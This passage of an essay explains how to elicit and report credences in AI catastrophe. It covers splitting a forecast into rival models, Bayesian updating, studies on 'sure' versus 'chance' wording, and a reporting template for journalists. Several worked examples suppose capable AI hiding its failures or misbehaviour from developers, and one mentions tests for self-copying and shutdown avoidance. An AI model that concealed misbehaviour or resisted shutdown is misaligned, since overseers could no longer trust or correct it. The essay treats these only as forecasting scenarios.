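She then lists rival models of how hard AI is to control. They must exclude one another and cover every possibility, so the last is "anything else". For each model, the interviewer asks, "If you learned that this was true, how likely would the catastrophe be?" Only afterwards does Ruth give her credence in each model. (The interviewer could add Lohn's questions about the strength of the evidence for and against.)

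| Model | Credence | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training keeps even very capable AI under control | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15 |
| Training sometimes fails, but small accidents reveal this first | 50% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Training sometimes fails, and capable AI hides it | 15% | 40% | 6 |
| Anything else | 5% | 5% | 0.25 |

The contributions add up to an overall credence of 7.9%, more than twice the 3% Ruth gave when asked directly. The third model alone contributes 6%. To keep her 3% without changing anything else, she would have to lower the chance in that model's row from 40% to about 7%.

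The interviewer shouldn't assume that the calculated figure is the right one. Ruth thinks again about the third model and realises that she had pictured a world in which nobody outside the AI companies was looking for hidden failures. She lowers the 40% to 20%, but can't honestly go down to 7%. Her overall credence is now 4.9%, and she concludes that her direct answer was too low.

Finally, the interviewer asks what evidence would move her. Ruth suggests a question that people could settle by the end of 2028: will outside testers show that a widely used AI model hid serious misbehaviour from its developer for at least three months? She thinks this has a probability of 10% under the first model, 20% under the second, 60% under the third and 20% under the last. Her credence that it will happen is therefore

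0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 23%

If the discovery happens, Bayes' theorem raises her credence in the third model from 15% to 39% and her overall credence in catastrophe to 9.4%. If it doesn't, these credences fall to 8% and 3.6%. This assumes the discovery would not also change the chance of catastrophe under each model, for instance by alarming governments. As a check, the average of 9.4% and 3.6%, weighted by 23% and 77%, is 4.9% again.

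Real questions of this kind have so far been less informative. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the best questions resolvable by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to one of its top questions to narrow the gap between the two sides, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only 1.2 points, or about 5%.

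The interviewer can repeat the exercise for another policy without starting again. If governments required outside testing before release, Ruth might lower the chances in the last three rows to 1%, 16% and 4%. Her credences in the models would stay the same, because she is only imagining the rule. Her overall credence would fall from 4.9% to 3.25%, with most of the drop coming from the second model, in which testers have visible failures to find.

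When several people take part, the interviewer should calculate each person's overall credence before applying a pooling rule, to avoid multiplying one person's chances by another's credences.

### Whether splitting the question improves accuracy

Nobody knows whether this procedure gives more accurate estimates of AI catastrophe than a direct question does. There are no outcomes to check the estimates against, and surveys so far have shown that the form of a question changes the answers but not which form is best.

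Splitting a question can introduce errors. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make the result too low, as Carlsmith warned, while listing separate dangers could make it too high. If Ruth's interviewer had divided the third model into three kinds of hidden failure, she might have given each 10% because each sounded plausible, doubling her credence in hidden failure without any new evidence. Asking her for the total first and dividing it afterwards would make that mistake easier to notice.

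Researchers could test the procedure on questions that will be resolved soon, such as how long a task AI agents will be able to complete by the end of next year. They would randomly assign some forecasters to answer directly and others to answer through rival models, then compare the groups' Brier scores, much as Karger and colleagues did for their own method. If the second group did better, that would be a reason to use the procedure for forecasts of AI progress, but a weaker reason to trust it for forecasts of extinction, where the models are harder to specify and nobody can correct them by counting outcomes.

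## How readers understand risk figures, and how to report them

A newspaper reporting Ruth's estimate would probably say there is "a 5% chance" of an AI catastrophe. It would leave out her models and her credences in them, and the word "chance" might suggest that she had counted similar cases. Psychologists have tested how much such wording changes what people infer from a number.

### "70% sure" and "a 70% chance"

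In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) compared confidence statements, such as "I am 70% sure", with likelihood statements, such as "I think there is a 70% chance". They expected speakers to use "sure" for things somebody could know and "chance" for things that seem random. This is roughly the division between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty.

Among 965 statements of uncertainty from two years of the *New York Times*, likelihood wording appeared in 71% of those about the future but only about 45% of those about the past or present. It appeared in 94% of predictions based on calculation or logic, and in 51% of those that were based on intuition or had no stated source.

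Listeners make the same association. In one experiment, 128 students read pairs of statements that gave the same number for the same event. For example, one speaker was 70% sure of winning a poker tournament, and another thought there was a 70% chance of winning it. The students then decided which speaker was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players. Among the 105 students who never matched both explanations to the same speaker, the average student matched 7.8 of 10 items as predicted, compared with 5 expected from guessing.

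The wording of a question also affected how people used evidence. A group of 299 students judged whether a friend called Tom had worn a cap the day before. They were told how often Tom wore a cap, and that they had either an impression or only a vague sense of having seen him in one. Some completed the sentence "I am __% sure" and the others "I'd say there is a __% chance". Average answers were similar, but the "chance" answers depended more on Tom's habits and the "sure" answers more on the memory. These differences were small, each explaining 3% or 4% of the variation in the answers, compared with 20% for Tom's habits.

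People are especially likely to express low credences in the language of chance. When 154 students chose the more natural wording for various events, they preferred "chance" in 68% of cases where they put the probability at 50% or less, and "sure" in 62% of cases where they put it higher. A forecaster with a 10% credence that AI will kill everyone will probably say there is "a 10% chance" of it rather than "I am 10% sure", and listeners may then assume that the figure comes from frequencies.

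### "I am certain" and "it is certain"

*There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain* (Løhre and Teigen, 2016) compares statements about the speaker, such as "I am 70% certain", with impersonal ones, such as "It is 70% certain" or "There is a 70% probability". People thought a doctor should be at least 69% certain before advising a patient to take a new treatment, but an impersonal probability of 60% was enough. For football matches, they also expected the figures in "I" statements to be about 10% higher on average than those in impersonal ones.

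The paper's title uses both wordings in one sentence, and both numbers are estimates of how likely the same result is. The sentence is therefore not a two-level estimate, in which the 70% would be a degree of confidence in the 60%.

Some of these experiments changed both the subject of the sentence and the word for probability at the same time. *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2017) separated the two changes. In that study, 192 people used two four-point scales to rate eight sentences that each gave an 80% probability of rain the next day. The first scale ran from the speaker's own opinion to objective facts or consensus, and the second from reasoning about current signs to reasoning about how often such signs come before rain. These are the average ratings for four of the sentences.

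| Sentence | Objectivity (1–4) | Reasoning from frequencies (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| I am 80% certain | 2.22 | 2.28 |
| It is 80% certain | 3.04 | 2.28 |
| I think there is an 80% probability | 2.01 | 2.46 |
| There is an 80% probability | 3.12 | 2.38 |

Across the eight sentences, removing the "I" raised the objectivity rating by about one point. Using "chance" or "probability" instead of "sure" or "certain" raised the frequency rating by only 0.13 points and had no clear effect on objectivity. So for a forecaster who wants readers to recognise a credence, keeping the "I" matters more than avoiding the word "chance". The L.A. Times headline about Hubinger's estimate left out his "I".

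In *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"*, Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017) showed 256 French speakers predictions about football matches that differed only in the subject of the sentence, such as "I am almost certain" or "It is almost certain" that a team would win. Both versions conveyed the same probability, but readers judged the impersonal one more informative and more likely to be based on statistics. Participants chose which of two web links to follow, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In another experiment, with 81 students, an expert seemed more knowledgeable when using "I", while a novice seemed more knowledgeable when using "it".

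In *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, Løhre and Teigen (2020) found that people accept uncertainty about the outcome of a decision more readily when the decision-maker says "It is uncertain" rather than "I am uncertain". Forecasters may therefore have a reason to present their ignorance as randomness. However, people did accept "I am uncertain" as a reason to postpone a decision and gather more information. These experiments were mostly about ordinary matters, so the effects could be larger or smaller for AI catastrophe.

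### Public estimates from 2026

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published in September 2026, listed several people's P(doom) side by side. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy had given 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10% to 25%, and Hinton 10% to 20%. None of the figures had a deadline. Axios did warn that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

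Readers can badly misinterpret a risk figure that has no deadline. Someone who was sure of a constant hazard of 1% a year would put the risk at 9.6% over ten years, 63% over a century and 99.99% over about 920 years. Readers of the list can't rule out that different deadlines explain why Yampolskiy's figure is so much higher than Musk's. According to *There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses P(doom) for the probability that AI ever kills everyone. A commenter there had mostly seen people discuss the next ten years or less.

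Axios also quoted Hinton as saying that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". This and his remark that nobody knows how to estimate the risk are consistent with his own figure of 10% to 20% if that figure is a credence. A gut feeling can be well informed, but Hinton's figure is unlikely to be as precise as a measured failure rate.

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade also sounded odd beside another of his views. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he considered current models low-risk. The two statements concern different AI systems. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone has a credence of 0.1% that today's models will cause extinction. The same person has a credence of 70% that AI far more capable than people will arrive within ten years, and a credence of 16% in extinction if it does. The total is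 about

0.1% + 0.70 × 16% = 11.3%

and less than a hundredth of it comes from current models. Tests showing that those models are safe could remove the 0.1%, but would reduce the 16% only if the results also said something about much more capable systems.

Ranges are ambiguous too, because the same range can describe the spread of forecasts within a group or the view of one person who can't be more precise. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This range probably runs from the lowest member's figure to the highest, since the group's members have their own forecasts and the same update compares their views on another milestone.

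A bet would distinguish the two cases. A member with a credence of 65% should be happy to pay $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens, and a member with a credence of 35% should be happy to sell it at that price. A single person with a range of 35–65% might refuse both to buy and to sell. Writing "Our individual estimates run from 35% to 65%" would remove the ambiguity. Amodei's range of 10% to 25% comes from one person, so it can't reflect disagreement between authors, but it could mean that he has no exact figure or that his figure has changed over time.

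### What a model implies and what its user believes

Some forecasters report the risk that their own picture of the future implies, while others first allow for the possibility that the picture is wrong. The forum post *Are we misreporting p(doom)s?* gives a P(doom) of 50%, even though its writer can't imagine a convincing future in which people continue to develop AI and things go well. The 50% allows for everything the writer doesn't know or hasn't considered.

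The total depends on the writer's credence in this picture and on the risk if the picture is wrong, as in Ord and colleagues' formula for an argument that may be flawed. The writer states neither number, and many combinations give 50%.

| Risk if the picture is wrong | Credence in the picture that gives a total of 50% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 40% | 17% |

A reader who sees only "50%" can't tell whether the writer half believes the bleak picture or mostly rejects it but still considers AI dangerous. The reader might also discount the figure, say to 25%, because forecasters are often wrong, but the writer has already allowed for that.

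The adjusted figure is the right one for making a decision. The unadjusted figure is more useful in an argument about how AI will develop, because other people can examine the picture behind it. Mixing the two makes comparisons between forecasters misleading. If the writer had reported 100% and a colleague with identical beliefs had reported 50%, they would have seemed to disagree sharply.

Weather services usually correct their simulations against past results before publishing a chance of rain, so a published 50% is an adjusted figure, like the writer's own. The writer thinks it is the share of simulations that produced rain, in which case a forecast of 100% ten days ahead might be right only half the time. Meteorologists can learn how much to adjust from thousands of earlier forecasts, while the writer has to guess.

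A commenter suggested that the writer was describing Knightian uncertainty, and the writer agreed. The term doesn't quite fit, because it refers to cases where people can't calculate the odds, and the writer had offered even odds. "Adjusted for the possibility that I'm wrong" would be clearer.

### Fixed words for likelihood and confidence

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have official systems for reporting how likely something is separately from how good the evidence is. These systems come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets standards for US intelligence analysts. Both assign probability ranges to fixed expressions.

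| Expression | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About even ("about as likely as not" or "roughly even chance") | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

The IPCC also rates its confidence in a finding on five levels, from very low to very high, according to the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. This rating is not a probability. ICD 203 has three confidence levels, high, moderate and low, and it forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two.

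Readers often misinterpret verbal expressions of likelihood. In a 24-country study that David Budescu and colleagues reported in 2014, members of the public took the IPCC's expressions to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each expression improved their understanding. In medicine, one official scale calls any risk above 1% "high", but students and doctors take "high risk" to mean something like 40% to 50%. Readers may similarly misunderstand AI developers who call a risk "very low" without giving a number.

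Fixed expressions also discard information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

The loss would be worse for AI catastrophe, where most of the disagreement is about low probabilities with very high stakes. Under the IPCC's system, 1% and 10% are both "very unlikely", yet the operator considering the $30 million safeguard should buy it at 10% and not at 1%. ICD 203 would also label a 10% risk of human extinction "very unlikely", a phrase that doesn't sound much like a warning.

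Readers can also misunderstand confidence ratings. Experiments by Ülkümen and colleagues illustrate that in everyday English, people use "confident" to say how probable something is. A reader who sees "low confidence that AI will cause extinction" could easily think it means extinction is improbable, when the analyst meant that the evidence is poor. It would be safer to describe the evidence directly, for example by saying that nobody has observed a comparable event and that the estimate depends on experts' judgement.

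### Reporting resilience

A forecaster can report an exact credence without implying that it is settled if they also report its resilience, meaning how little it would change in response to new evidence. They then don't need to replace "10%" with a vague range such as "5% to 25%", which doesn't tell readers what the forecaster believes now.

Suppose two forecasters both have a credence of 10% in AI catastrophe by 2050 and a credence of 20% that researchers will discover a certain kind of hidden misbehaviour within two years.

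| | Credence if researchers discover it | Credence if they don't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile estimate | 22% | 7% | 4.8 percentage points |
| Resilient estimate | 11% | 9.75% | 0.4 percentage points |

In both rows, the possible later credences average 10%, as they should for a consistent person. The fragile estimate is a reason to watch the research closely, and perhaps to delay an expensive decision if waiting is safe. With the resilient estimate, there would be little point in waiting for this result.

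A statement of a credence's resilience has to name the evidence and the period. A credence may barely change after another year of ordinary safety tests but change a great deal if an AI system escapes from its developer's control. Under ICD 203, analysts should similarly identify, where appropriate, developments that would change how uncertain they are.

A credence can also be resilient because the forecaster is dogmatic, rather than because the evidence is good. Forecasters may also be wrong about their own resilience, as when Robins raised his P(doom) to 17.42% mainly because he had changed his method. Readers can compare what forecasters say would move them with what has moved them before. A forecaster whose figure tripled last year should have a good explanation for saying it will hardly change this year.

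### Whether extra information confuses readers

Many readers will see only a headline, and extra numbers could confuse them or weaken a warning. The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that explicit probabilities seem strange to most people, especially when they support a claim that already sounds strange. It recommends plain statements such as "It's risky" for general audiences. One commenter objects that people had dismissed earlier warnings because the warnings seemed to rest on minuscule probabilities, so it was important to say that the probability was not minuscule.

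"It's risky" is too vague, because it fits a credence of 0.1% as well as one of 50%. A plain warning also needs a figure so that it doesn't exaggerate the risk. Another commenter thought "bad things are likely" would reach more people than "bad things are 50% likely", but a forecaster with a credence of 10% can't honestly call the catastrophe likely.

There is better evidence that people trust information less when told that its basis is weak. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* describes three experiments on public health information with 6,489 participants in total. People trusted the information less and used it less in their decisions when a label said that the evidence was poor or of uncertain quality. A label saying the evidence was good made no significant difference compared with no label.

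Some loss of trust is appropriate when the evidence is poor. It is more worrying that people treated unlabelled information much like information backed by good evidence. A forecaster who admits relying on judgement could therefore have less influence than one who gives 10% on equally weak grounds without saying so. Journalists could reduce this problem by describing the basis of every estimate they list, instead of leaving that to the most candid forecasters.

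Wide ranges can also give the wrong impression. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues found that readers perceive them as uncertain. But a climate scientist can be more certain that the temperature will rise by between one and five degrees than by between two and three, because the wider range covers more possibilities.

More detail doesn't always confuse people, though. In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues tested several ways for central banks to present forecasts to the public and to experts. Participants understood fan charts well, in which shaded bands around a central forecast show the possible outcomes. These charts conveyed both the expected outcome and the uncertainty better than the other formats tested. Economic forecasts are more familiar than forecasts of extinction, so this is only indirect support for publishing two-level estimates of AI risk, but it suggests that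 layout matters as well as the amount of information.

A sensible compromise is to put one credence in the headline, with the forecaster's name, the event and the deadline. The text below can describe the credence's resilience and the models behind it, for readers who need them to make a decision.

### A reporting template

Lena Brandt, a fictional researcher, has a 20% credence that AI will cause human extinction by 2050. A newspaper could collect the following in a short interview with her, or take it from a longer one like Ruth's.

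| What to report | Brandt's answer |
|---|---|
| Event and deadline | AI causes human extinction by the end of 2050 |
| Policy assumed | Governments add no new laws on AI |
| Overall credence | 20%, adjusted for the possibility that her main worry is mistaken |
| Models behind it | 30% credence that very capable AI will hide its failures, with a 60% risk if so and 3% if not |
| Basis | Judgement informed by safety tests, with no comparable past cases |
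| Resilience | 35% if outside testers catch a widely used model hiding serious misbehaviour by the end of 2028, and 15% if they don't |

The figures are consistent. The models give 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 3% = 20.1%. Brandt thinks there is a 25% probability that testers will make the discovery, so the average of her possible later credences is 0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15% = 20%.

The usual headline would be "There is a 20% chance AI will wipe out humanity, scientist warns". With the template, it could become:

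**"I'd put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2050 at 20%," says researcher**

*Lena Brandt's figure is a personal judgement and assumes that governments pass no new AI laws. Most of it comes from her fear that very capable AI will hide its failures, which she thinks is 30% likely. She would raise her estimate to 35% if outside testers caught a widely used model hiding serious misbehaviour by the end of 2028, and lower it to 15% if they didn't.*
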